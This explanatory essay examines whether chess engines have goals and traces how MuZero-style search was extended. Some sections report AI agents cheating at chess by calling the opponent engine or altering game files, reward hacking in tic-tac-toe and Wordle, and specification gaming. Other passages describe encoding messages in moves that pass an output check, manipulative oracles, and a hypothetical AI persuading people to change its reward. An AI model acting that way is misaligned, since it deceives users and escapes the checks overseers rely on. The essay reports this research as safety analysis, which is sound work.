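| Soares | The engine wants to win, to a degree | No sign of wanting |
| Bengio and colleagues | The engine prefers winning | No preference, but it still has a goal |
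| *Chess bots do not have goals* | "Trying to win" fits | It no longer fits, so winning is not really the goal |
| Hubinger | The engine searches by a criterion, so it has an objective | The search does not cover these events |
| MacDermott and colleagues | High score for winning | Zero or low score for these outcomes |

The competing views on whether Stockfish "really" wants to win are all compatible with the same behaviour, so the dispute is mostly about words. Some people require a goal to persist outside the game, and others don't. Both sides could accept that Stockfish steers legal positions toward a high score.

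An engine's goal is easier to change if the engine contains an explicit objective. If a programmer reversed the sign of every score in Stockfish's search, then from its next move it would steer toward positions it had previously rated as bad. A policy network that outputs moves directly has no such score to reverse, and making it play to lose would generally take new training. AlphaZero falls in between, because its search would follow the reversed objective while its policy network still favored moves that suited the old one.

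The other disagreement about behaviour concerns systems that can observe and do more than a chess engine. *Chess bots do not have goals* predicts that a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any desire to win, because its training would reward only chess. It allows at most that the model might pick up search routines useful for other tasks. Soares expects that any AI able to complete long and difficult tasks in the real world will keep returning to some target whatever gets in the way, and that it will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He also thinks the target is unlikely to be exactly the one its programmers intended.

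These predictions could both be right, since training a language model on chess differs from training it on long tasks in the world. They conflict over intermediate cases, such as a model that learns to win at chess while it has tools for acting outside the game. A standard chess engine can't provide evidence either way, because both views imply that it would ignore an overturned board.

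## Why the search stays within the game

Four limits could explain why a chess engine doesn't respond to an overturned board. Its environment model represents only positions, its output is always a legal move, its objective covers only the game, and its training, if it had any, rewarded nothing outside the game. An ordinary engine has all four limits, so its play can't show which of them matters. Imagining an engine with only one of them removed helps separate their effects.

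### Removing one limit at a time

Suppose AlphaZero's environment model also described its human opponent, including how tired they are, which openings they know and what they tend to overlook. The engine could then choose an objectively weaker move because this opponent would probably answer it badly. Strong human players already do this. But at the engine's turn, every branch would still begin with a legal move, and the engine would use all its information about the opponent to win at chess.

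Suppose Stockfish keeps its usual environment model but gets one extra output, a command that shuts down the opponent's computer. Its play wouldn't change, because the search takes its candidate moves from the rules of chess, and the command isn't among them. If a programmer added the command to the list, the environment model would have no position to return for it, so the programmer would also have to write a rule that the opponent then forfeits. With that rule, Stockfish would give the command on its first move, since no chess move scores higher than a certain win.

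Because MuZero learns its model, it would need only a list of moves that included the command, and training games in which the command worked, to use it in its search. If the command ended games in MuZero's favour, the policy would come to give it a higher probability, as it does with any strong move. When the model is learned, only the list of moves keeps such an action out of the search, whereas hand-coded rules also exclude it from the environment model.

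The objective could also extend beyond the game. Suppose it is +1 if the opponent comes back for another game the next day. Giving this objective to the search of a fully trained AlphaZero would have no effect, because the positions in its tree contain no information about the next day. But a new value network trained on this objective, with enough games against people, might learn that players tend to return after a narrow loss. The search would then favor narrow wins. The engine could thus influence how people spend their time, even though it plays only legal moves and its model doesn't represent people.

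Deep Blue also stayed within the game, though nobody trained it on rewards, so the lack of outside rewards in training can't be the whole explanation. But training does affect which patterns a network learns. Suppose AlphaZero trained against a program that crashed in certain positions, and the training software recorded each crash as a win. The network would learn to rate those positions highly and the search would favour moves that led to them, so the engine would exploit a fault in another program without having any representation of programs.

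More computing power doesn't remove any of these limits, because it only lets the engine search deeper into the same tree. An engine with unlimited power could search every line to the end and play perfectly, but after the last move it would still do nothing until it was given another position.

Bengio and colleagues consider a goal, intelligence and the ability to act necessary for dangerous agency, and an engine is narrow in all three. They claim that removing any one of them would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The examples of the returning players and the crashing program suggest that an engine's influence can extend past a single limit, though the effects stay small while the other limits hold. Their own proposal for a safe AI restricts two of the three conditions, because agency comes in degrees and they consider redundancy essential to safety.

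### Checking every output in advance

The MIRI staff member who replied to *Chess bots do not have goals* argued that chess engines are safe because they have very few possible outputs. It is trivially easy to generate them all in advance and check whether any is liable to kill everyone. He thought this might still work with a list several orders of magnitude longer than that of chess moves. A general system has too many possible outputs, in too many settings, for anyone to check them all by hand, which he called a key reason he thinks alignment is hard.

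Checking chess moves for harm is quick, because AlphaZero's network can represent only 4,672 of them and each, such as moving a rook, is harmless in itself. But this check treats each move separately, while a move's effect can depend on earlier moves and on who reads them. With 35 legal moves available, one move can carry about 5 bits of information, and 40 moves can carry about 205 bits, enough for a 25-character message. A program built to send messages could spell one out using only moves that pass the check, though it would play chess very badly.

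Real engines don't do this, because their objective doesn't reward being understood and their model doesn't include a reader. The argument from an engine's small number of outputs is therefore convincing partly because of the engine's other limits.

A short list of outputs isn't always necessary for safety either. Theorem provers, which search for mathematical proofs, can produce far more outputs than anyone could list. But the staff member guessed that the vast majority of these provers are basically safe, even under heavy optimisation, though he could imagine designs that might generalise dangerously.

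The essay argues that the criterion should be how narrow the training is, not the number of outputs. By that criterion, a language model trained on chess probably would not come to want to win, even though it can output any text.

One commenter similarly argued that any concepts AlphaGo has can describe only the board and the opponent's possible moves. The commenter cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AlphaGo has 8.2 million weights, perhaps too few to represent much else. Language models, by contrast, learn about people from huge amounts of text. The commenter gave the example of GPT-4o, which learned to win users' approval by flattering them.

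The staff member was less confident that narrow training is a barrier. He noted that companies are spending heavily on virtual training environments and that nobody knows how closely an environment must resemble the real world to produce a given level of ability.

### When the output is advice

The few-outputs argument is harder to apply when a person acts on the engine's moves. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose building chess oracles, AIs that can affect the world only by sending messages. Before a game, a player is randomly paired with one of two oracles, both much stronger than the player. The friendly one is built to help the player win, and the "anti-aligned" one to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of getting each but not which one is advising. In the simplest version, each message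 is a single suggested move.

The oracles would learn by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, with another AI as the player. The opponent would train separately, so that it wouldn't adapt to the oracles. People could then take over as the players.

Following the advice of an oracle that is probably hostile is sometimes better than ignoring it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the oracle knows which. A random choice wins 10% of the time. If the oracle has a 30% chance of being friendly, following its advice wins 30% of the time. A chess player in a nearly lost position is in a similar situation, but bad advice can do much more harm in a level position. Miller and colleagues would therefore measure the probability of friendliness at which players stop ignoring the oracle. They would consider 40% a worse result than 20%, because people could use fewer oracles at the higher threshold.

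To succeed, the anti-aligned oracle would have to model people. An obviously bad suggestion would reveal its intent, so it would have to steer toward positions where a losing move looks good. Whether a move looks good depends on how people see chess, which the oracle can't learn from self-play. It might also start with good advice to gain trust, but the player might then reach a position good enough to win without further help.

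The friendly oracle might have to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong, because the strongest move can look strange to a person. It couldn't prove its intentions by what it said, because the anti-aligned oracle could say the same things.

Part of the necessary model of people already exists. Miller and colleagues cite McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who adapted AlphaZero to predict human moves and had some success predicting serious mistakes.

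Stockfish's suggestions affect what players do, but it doesn't choose moves for that effect. An anti-aligned oracle could choose from exactly the same moves to manipulate a player. Unlike Stockfish, it would model the player's beliefs and have an objective that depends on the player's decisions.

The MIRI staff member was asking whether any output could be catastrophic, and losing a chess game is not. His argument still holds for catastrophes, but limiting a system to a short list of harmless-looking outputs doesn't guarantee that it affects only the board. How much an AI could manipulate a person through chess moves alone is still unknown, since the oracles are only a proposal.

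### Language models that can reach the game's files

The closest thing to an experiment on removing these limits uses language models instead of engines. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, exploit flaws in a chess task. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents, with software that let them use tools as well as write text.

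Their board-game tests use 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 Go positions. The agent starts from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo, which the instructions present as another model's agent. The agent has an hour and up to six restarts. The instructions describe a tournament meant to evaluate the agent's playing ability but do not explicitly forbid help from an engine.

Besides making moves, the agent can read and change files on the system that runs the game. Some of these files explain how to get move suggestions from the opponent's engine. Phan and colleagues count any attempt to get such help, or to alter the game or the opponent, as cheating even if it fails, but they don't count merely reading the files.

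| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average score over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Stockfish had the same objective in these games and started every chess game from the losing side. It did nothing except reply with legal moves, because its search covers only those.

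The extra outputs made it possible for every agent to cheat, but cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0% doesn't show that it is honest in general, since it cheated in every test in several other categories. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

The software around a model also affects how much it cheats. When Phan and colleagues moved several models from their makers' own software to one general system, cheating in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 50% to 94% for Muse Spark 1.3. It fell from 31% to 14% for Kimi K3.

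Some agents may have thought that using an engine was allowed. Phan and colleagues examined this in a similar chess test designed by Dean Valentine. The test's instructions said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. When they changed that sentence to refer to chess ability against other players, cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for Astra is far too large to be due to chance.

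They also added reminders to their own chess test, telling the agents either to do their own work or simply not to cheat. Astra and Fable didn't cheat at all with either reminder. Muse Spark 1.3 still cheated in 27% of games with the first reminder and 20% with the second, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 73% and 87%. Unclear instructions can therefore explain much of Astra's cheating but very little of Gemini's.

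Language models also differ from engines in simpler games. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played tic-tac-toe against a program that never makes a mistake, so they could not win honestly. Some changed the record of the game, its rules or the opponent. When the instructions were about not losing, models frequently left the game rather than make a move that might lose. Stockfish's search cannot leave the game, so it must choose a move even when every move loses.

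*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models ten successive games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and let them remember earlier games. The solution was hidden where a model could find it. Models often played several games before discovering this, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The models had expanded their repertoire with an action nobody had described to them, whereas a chess engine's list of moves never grows with experience.

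Unlike Stockfish, the language models in these experiments encode information about computers and people, can do more than make moves, receive their objectives in words, and were trained on many kinds of task. Because these differences occur together, none of the experiments isolates a single limit.

### Narrow training on top of broad knowledge

Some separate evidence bears on the claim that narrow training keeps a system narrow. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. The paper compares four pairs of models, where the second model in each pair is the first after further reinforcement learning on reasoning, with training data that included maths and coding problems.

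They tested the models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service assistant must send every customer a link to rate its work, but can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers.

All four models gamed their tasks more often after the reasoning training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across models, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The change extended to tasks quite unlike maths and coding, though some of the models had also trained on a broader range of tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

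This evidence limits the essay writer's argument without refuting it. AlphaZero's network starts from random weights and takes only the board as input, so its narrow training teaches it only about the game. But a language model has already learned about customers, quotas and ratings when its narrow training begins. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues didn't train any model on chess, so they didn't test the writer's prediction that such training would produce no desire to win.

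They also found that every model they tested gamed its tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the effect was weak and varied between settings. More computation can make a language model more likely to act outside the intended task, whereas Stockfish's search never includes such an action, however long it runs.

### Russell's AlphaGo

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable version of AlphaGo that discovers the world outside the game. In self-play, AlphaGo wins only about half its games however strong it becomes, because its opponent improves just as fast. Russell's version would notice that a Go board alone doesn't explain things like where the opponent's moves come from or what carries out its own calculations. By experimenting, it would work out that a computer and other beings exist. It would learn to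 communicate with them through patterns of stones and persuade them to change its reward so that it always received +1.

Russell specifies that this system would have a design closer to that of a human-level AI, so the story is not about AlphaGo with faster hardware. Designers would have to add several things to the real system:

- **Evidence of an outside world.** In self-play, the positions that AlphaGo Zero receives contain almost no trace of the computer or of people.
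- **A reason to explain that evidence.** Hand-coded rules already give the search the next position, and training rewards only accurate predictions of the winner and of the search's choices.
- **A way to experiment.** The search chooses moves for their predicted result. It would need to value moves for what they might reveal and remember the answers.
- **An objective that covers the reward signal itself.** Persuading somebody to change the reward would not raise a trained AlphaGo's predicted chance of winning the game for any move.

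MuZero has part of what is missing, because it learns its environment model from observations. But its training favours only what helps to predict policies, values and rewards. MuZero would model the people who control its reward only if their behaviour showed up in its observations and affected the reward.

### Whether the planning skill would carry over

Even without these limits, an engine might not plan well outside its game. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* accepts that AI may surpass people in many technical fields, but doubts that it will have a similar advantage in long-term strategy. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, like designing a bridge, because people can judge the result. A strategy for running a large company takes years to produce results, and nobody can assess it with confidence beforehand.

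The main argument is that the world becomes unpredictable at long range. A sophisticated weather model far outperforms a simple one over a few days, but its advantage disappears further ahead. Likewise, a deep tree of moves and countermoves helps little if the predictions fail after the first few moves. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because the rules of the game give the correct position at any depth.

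Barak and Edelman support the argument with cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, compared with 7.4 for male doctors, though the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that other qualities matter more for running a company. The scores are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the range of human ability. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might do better with smarter executives, though they don't find this very plausible.

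Their second argument concerns training. Suppose a program gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It avoids all the dead ends in about 13% of attempts at a 40-step task, but in only about one in 28,500 attempts at a 200-step task, so it rarely gets useful feedback on the longer task. Barak and Edelman say AlphaZero succeeded partly because chess allows few moves in each position, and because a program can return to a position and try something else, which isn't possible in real life.

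This second argument is weaker now than when Barak and Edelman made it. At that time, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Phan and colleagues point out that it has since been used to train language models to carry out long series of actions on computers. Many computer tasks can also restart from a saved state, as the board games in their benchmark do. But this progress doesn't test the claim about strategies that take years and depend on many people. One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy that could give an AI a significant advantage, because the AI would need only one.

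The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that superhuman skill has limits even within the game. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500. By the Elo formula, it would then score about three points in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

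The estimate assumes that each lost pawn subtracts the same number of points, however many pawns are already missing. An engine trained to play people from such positions might do considerably better, because it could learn which positions people handle badly, as Miller and colleagues' oracles would.

A commenter on the essay noted that even a perfect player can't beat a careful beginner at tic-tac-toe, while superior skill counts for far more in chess and Go, which have much richer strategy. If that trend continued, the commenter argued, skill would count for even more in the real world, which is richer than any board game. Barak and Edelman instead expect unpredictability to reduce the advantage of skill. The engines' results don't show which view is right, because chess and Go combine rich strategy with rules that determine exactly what follows each move.

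## From MuZero toward general agents: how far the method has been carried

MuZero could search without hand-coded rules, but it needed a short list of possible actions, an environment where chance played little part, a lot of training and a new network for each game. From 2021 onward, researchers lifted these restrictions one at a time. Others combined the same kind of search with language models.

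### Actions that nobody can list

MuZero's search keeps an entry for each possible action at every position. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint already has ten million possible actions, and a real joint can take any angle. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at random and searches only among those.

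The selection rule has to allow for the sampling. Suppose a policy for steering a car draws ten angles, eight of them close to 0° and two close to 30°. The policy's preference for driving straight already shows in the number of samples. If the rule also gave each angle near 0° a higher P, it would count that preference twice. Sampled MuZero therefore replaces P(a) with

P(a) × (share of the samples that are a) / (probability of sampling a)

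When the samples come from the policy itself, P(a) cancels with the probability of sampling a, so each of the ten angles gets a weight of 1/10.

Hubert and colleagues prove that estimates from the sampled actions approach those for the full set as the number of samples grows. The typical error shrinks with the square root of that number, so quadrupling the samples halves it. In Go, the program played well while considering only a small fraction of the possible moves. It also learned to control simulated bodies in two standard sets of tasks, whereas earlier attempts to extend AlphaZero or MuZero to continuous actions had worked only on very simple tasks. Programmers still have to specify what the program can move and how far.

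### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function returns one next state for each action, so its search can misjudge a move when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a coin lands after the player's move, and the player then chooses between replies X and Y. X wins after heads and Y wins after tails. A player who sees the coin can always win, so the original move is worth 1. But a model with a single next state represents heads and tails the same way. Each reply wins half the time from that state, so a deeper search values the move at 0.5.

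*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which divides each step in two. An action leads to an afterstate, the situation before chance has acted, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after a player has moved but before the next dice roll. The network learns a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each. The search chooses among actions in ordinary states, but in afterstates it follows outcomes in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

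Antonoglou and colleagues report that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best other programs at backgammon and the sliding-tile game 2048. It also played Go as well as the original MuZero.

### Fewer simulations and less practice

Gumbel MuZero changes how the search divides its simulations among moves at the root. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each move's policy probability and keeps the few moves with the highest totals, which amounts to sampling several different moves from the policy. With 16 simulations and four candidates, it simulates each candidate twice, drops the worse two, and simulates each of the others four more times. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) prove that choosing moves this way improves on the policy if the search's move values are correct. Gumbel MuZero performed about as well as MuZero with the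 usual number of simulations and much better with very few.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which makes three changes to MuZero so that it needs less practice. It adds a loss term that pulls each predicted hidden state toward the one the network computes from the real next screen, so the model learns from every frame, even when no points are scored. The network also predicts the total reward over several steps, which is easier than predicting the exact frame on which a point arrives. When training on old games, the program relies less on the recorded rewards and more on a new search, because the recorded actions came from a worse policy than the current one.

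EfficientZero played each Atari game for about two hours, about a fifty-thousandth of the play behind MuZero's main Atari results. Its mean score was above 190% of the human tester's, and its median was above 100%. MuZero's mean was far higher, at 4,999%, though the two tests used different selections of games. EfficientZero V2 (2024) also handles continuous actions, and it beat DreamerV3, a leading program that trains its policy inside a learned model, on 50 of 66 tasks.

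MuZero Unplugged learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings, with no new play. In the earlier Reanalyze version of MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the learned model to re-plan past episodes 90% of the time, and MuZero Unplugged raises this to 100%. It set new records on a benchmark for learning from recorded Atari games and control tasks. A program that learns this way can't try out actions, so if its model overrates one that never appears in the recordings, no later experience will correct the error.

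All these programs still used a separately trained network for each task. UniZero (2024) trained a single network on eight Atari games, using a transformer that keeps track of earlier states. Its successor ScaleZero (2025) adds groups of weights that can specialise, because different tasks otherwise pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. One ScaleZero network did about as well as networks trained on single tasks. Each task still came with its own reward, so the network had not learned to take on an unfamiliar game.

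### Compressing video

MuZero's best-known practical use is video compression. An encoder must decide how much detail to discard from each frame, and the bits it uses on one scene are not available for the next. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applies MuZero to these decisions in VP9, a format YouTube uses.

The aim was the best picture quality within a size limit, which is hard to express as a single reward. The team therefore turned the task into a game in which the program received +1 if it did better on a video than it usually had in the past, and −1 if it did worse. Compared with the standard method, the program reduced file size by 6.28% on average at the same measured quality. DeepMind later reported an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

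The saving is useful, but the task is unusually similar to a board game. The program chooses from a fixed list of compression settings, a formula measures the result, and the program can encode the same video any number of times without risk.

### Searching over formal proofs

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A position is the set of statements still to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short line of code that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. Lean then computes exactly which statements remain to be proved.

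Nobody can list every possible tactic, so AlphaProof samples them from a language model, much as Sampled MuZero samples actions. The same network estimates how many steps remain in the proof. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a statement into two parts. AlphaProof has to prove both, so the search values the position by the harder part.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, solved a fourth, and the combined result was equivalent to a silver medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. AlphaProof had trained on some 80 million formal statements, which a language model produced by translating about a million informal problems.

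AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero than to MuZero because Lean supplies an exact model of the environment and checks whether a proof is complete. AlphaProof can work on a wide range of problems because Lean can express most of mathematics and the language model proposes the proof steps.

### Rules that a language model writes

Most new games don't come with a program like Lean, and MuZero would need a great deal of practice to learn one. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write the rules as a program:

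1. An agent plays a few games at random and records what happens. The experiments used five recordings per game.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the recordings and a description of the rules, then writes the game as Python code.
3. The system turns the recorded steps into tests. When the code fails one, the language model receives the error and revises the code, up to a limit of 500 calls.
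4. MCTS searches with the finished code, using 1,000 simulations for each move. It scores new positions with random rollouts or with a value function that the language model also writes.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs: the state after each action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the payoffs at the end, and what each player can see. Programmers give AlphaZero nearly the same information, except for the last item. A forerunner, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), also used MCTS to write the code, with branches that added lines, improved predictions or fixed bugs.

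Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. In the five games without hidden information, the generated rules were correct, and the search played about as well as one with the true rules. In all five, it also beat Gemini when Gemini chose its own moves. The method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games.

It did worst at writing the rules of Gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. Even after 500 calls, the code predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly. It still outscored Gemini, but only because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. The results show that the rules were mostly right, but they don't show superhuman play, because none of the opponents was a specialist engine or a strong human player.

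This kind of model is easier to reuse than MuZero's. A programmer could make the program play to lose by reversing the payoffs in one function. If the search uses random rollouts, the program would play for the new goal from its next move, because it has no policy or value network trained for the old one.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn the type of an opposing piece only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at over 10^33, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The best earlier methods for poker need more computation as hidden information grows, so they could not handle Stratego.

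Hidden information also changes what makes a move good. In chess, a move's value depends only on the position and what happens next, but in Stratego it also depends on what the player would have done with different pieces. For example, advancing a weak piece works as a bluff only if the player often advances strong pieces the same way.

The team's program, Ataraxos, has one network for policy and value and another, the belief network, that estimates what the hidden pieces are. Both learn from self-play, where the true arrangement is known. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

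1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each possible move, the program plays out the next 40 plies from many of these arrangements, using its policy for both sides.
3. It averages the network's values for the positions it reaches.
4. It adjusts the policy toward the moves with higher averages, then picks a move at random from the adjusted policy so that it stays hard to predict.

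Suppose an attack is worth +0.4 if the hidden piece is a captain and −0.8 if it is a bomb. If the belief network gives a 30% chance of a bomb, the attack's expected value is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.8 = +0.04. If the chance rises to 40%, the value falls to −0.08, and the program will tend to avoid the attack.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for weaknesses over three weeks. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, another former champion considered this a large handicap for the program. The match is good evidence of superhuman play in normal games, but it doesn't test the kind of specially trained attack that beat KataGo.

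Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* puts the cost of training at under 8,000 dollars, compared with several million for DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program. The cost was lower partly because of a fast simulator, which can also start a game from any mid-game position, as the search requires. The same approach produced leading programs for three other games with hidden information, but Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

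Games with hidden information don't always require search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. The network learned only from self-play and the final result of each game. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The researchers also had a simulator that produces over 40 million frames a second.

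### Why tree search has transferred poorly to language models

Writing text looks like an easy case for MCTS. The position is the text so far, and each move adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the end, so the environment model is exact.

The number of possible moves is one problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 sequences of ten tokens, compared with about 3 × 10^15 lines of ten plies in chess. A good policy rules out nearly all of them, but many different wordings of the same idea remain. MCTS identifies the best move through repeated visits, which here may be spread across these equivalent wordings.

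Scoring an unfinished answer is harder still. A chess position has a definite result with best play, and self-play provides millions of finished games from which a network can learn to predict that result. A half-finished argument may look promising and still fail, and for many questions no program can score the final answer either.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes a failed attempt to use tree search. The team divided answers into steps and searched over them with a value network. To keep the tree manageable, they limited how far each position could branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train a value network accurate enough to guide the search. The search helped somewhat when the model was answering questions, but the team couldn't get the model to keep improving by learning from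 its own searches. The model they released learned from whole answers, without tree search.

Leaving out the tree greatly reduces the guidance that training gets from each attempt. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo using modern tools, compares the two methods. When a language model gets a reward only for its final answer, training has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens were responsible. In AlphaZero's training, an 80-ply game provides 80 sets of improved move probabilities as well as the result. A search with few simulations can fail to improve on the policy, so the podcast summary's claim that MCTS suggests a "strictly better action" at every move is too strong.

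AlphaProof avoids these difficulties because its moves are whole tactics, Lean rejects invalid ones immediately, and a finished proof is certainly correct. With code world models, the language model writes a program that simulates the game, and MCTS uses it to search over a short list of moves rather than over text.

### Planning with less search, or none

Two papers from October 2026 are about how much search a learned model needs to make a robot or simulated body reach a goal. In both, the user gives the program a picture of the desired result. The model predicts hidden states from camera images, and the usual planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

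Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which doesn't build a tree. It draws a few hundred sequences of actions at random, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats the process many times. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest search that still performed about as well as the full one. The search it chose used between 3.3% and 80% of the full number of sequences, depending on the model and the task.

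In Push-T, where the program pushes a T-shaped block into place, one planner succeeded in 96% of development trials whether it searched 2,400 or 9,000 sequences, even though the two searches chose different actions. But another planner's success rate on the same task fell from 95% to 89% with the smaller search.

*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses actions without the search. One network, the inverse model, predicts the next action from the current picture and a goal picture. A second network, the forward model, predicts the result of that action, and the inverse model predicts another action from there. After five such steps, the program acts and takes a new picture. Both networks learn from recorded behaviour without rewards, because any later picture in a recording can serve as the goal for an earlier one.

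The program reached its goals in 86.8% of trials across four tasks, compared with 70.9% for LeWM, a planner that uses CEM, and it planned 1.9 to 16.5 times as fast. On the hardest version of Push-T, it succeeded in only 42% of trials, which was still the best result in the comparison.

These results agree with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that, in most tasks, MuZero gained little from search after training. They don't show that a Go engine could do without search. The robot has no opponent in these tasks, and many sequences of actions reach the goal, whereas a single wrong move can lose a game of Go.

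### What each system must be handed

The builders of each of these systems supply something it can't learn on its own. In the table, "resets" means the ability to return to an earlier situation and try again.

| System | What follows an action | Possible actions | Reward or goal | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Hand-coded rules | Listed by programmers | Rules of the game | To any position |
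| MuZero | Learned from practice | Listed by programmers | Supplied by the game | To the start of a game |
| Sampled MuZero | Learned from practice | A list or range to sample from | Supplied by the task | To the start of an attempt |
| MuZero Unplugged | Learned from recordings | Set by the task | Rewards in the recordings | None in training |
| MuZero for video | Learned from practice | List of compression settings | Comparison with its own past results | To the start of a video |
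| AlphaProof | Lean | Any tactic Lean accepts | A proof that Lean accepts | To any step of a proof |
| Code world models | Code from a language model | Code from a language model | Code from a language model | To any position |
| Ataraxos | Hand-coded simulator | Rules of the game | Rules of the game | To any position |
| Du and colleagues' program | Learned from recordings | Range set by the task | A picture of the goal | None in training |

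The learned models changed the first column. They also let the search return to a stored hidden state, so it doesn't need to go back to the middle of a game. The other two columns changed much less. In every row, people decide what counts as success, using points, written rules or a picture.

The cost of strong play has fallen much faster than this list of requirements has shortened. Jang says a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

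### Does a learned model bring engines closer to general agents?

DeepMind argues that MuZero is a step toward general-purpose algorithms, partly because a program doesn't have to model everything around it. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the example that, when it rains, knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

Later work supports DeepMind's description of the algorithm as general. With modest changes, the method has learned board games, video games, control of simulated bodies, games of chance and video compression. But it hasn't produced a general agent. Each use required training a new network for its own tasks, so the network that compresses video can't play chess.

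Another view is that the need for hand-coded rules was never the main obstacle to general agents. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning a new task requires a new reward and perhaps new actions, and that practice in the real world can be slow, costly or unsafe. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds that prediction errors build up over time and that skills learned in a simulator may not carry over to reality.

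Oh still expects learned models to help, because a program could use the same model of its environment to pursue many goals. MuZero's model is poorly suited to this, since it learns mainly what matters for one reward. The model that Du and colleagues trained without rewards is a better example, because a user can set a new goal by supplying a new picture. But people had to collect the recordings first, and Oh considers how a system could form its own goals to be an open problem.

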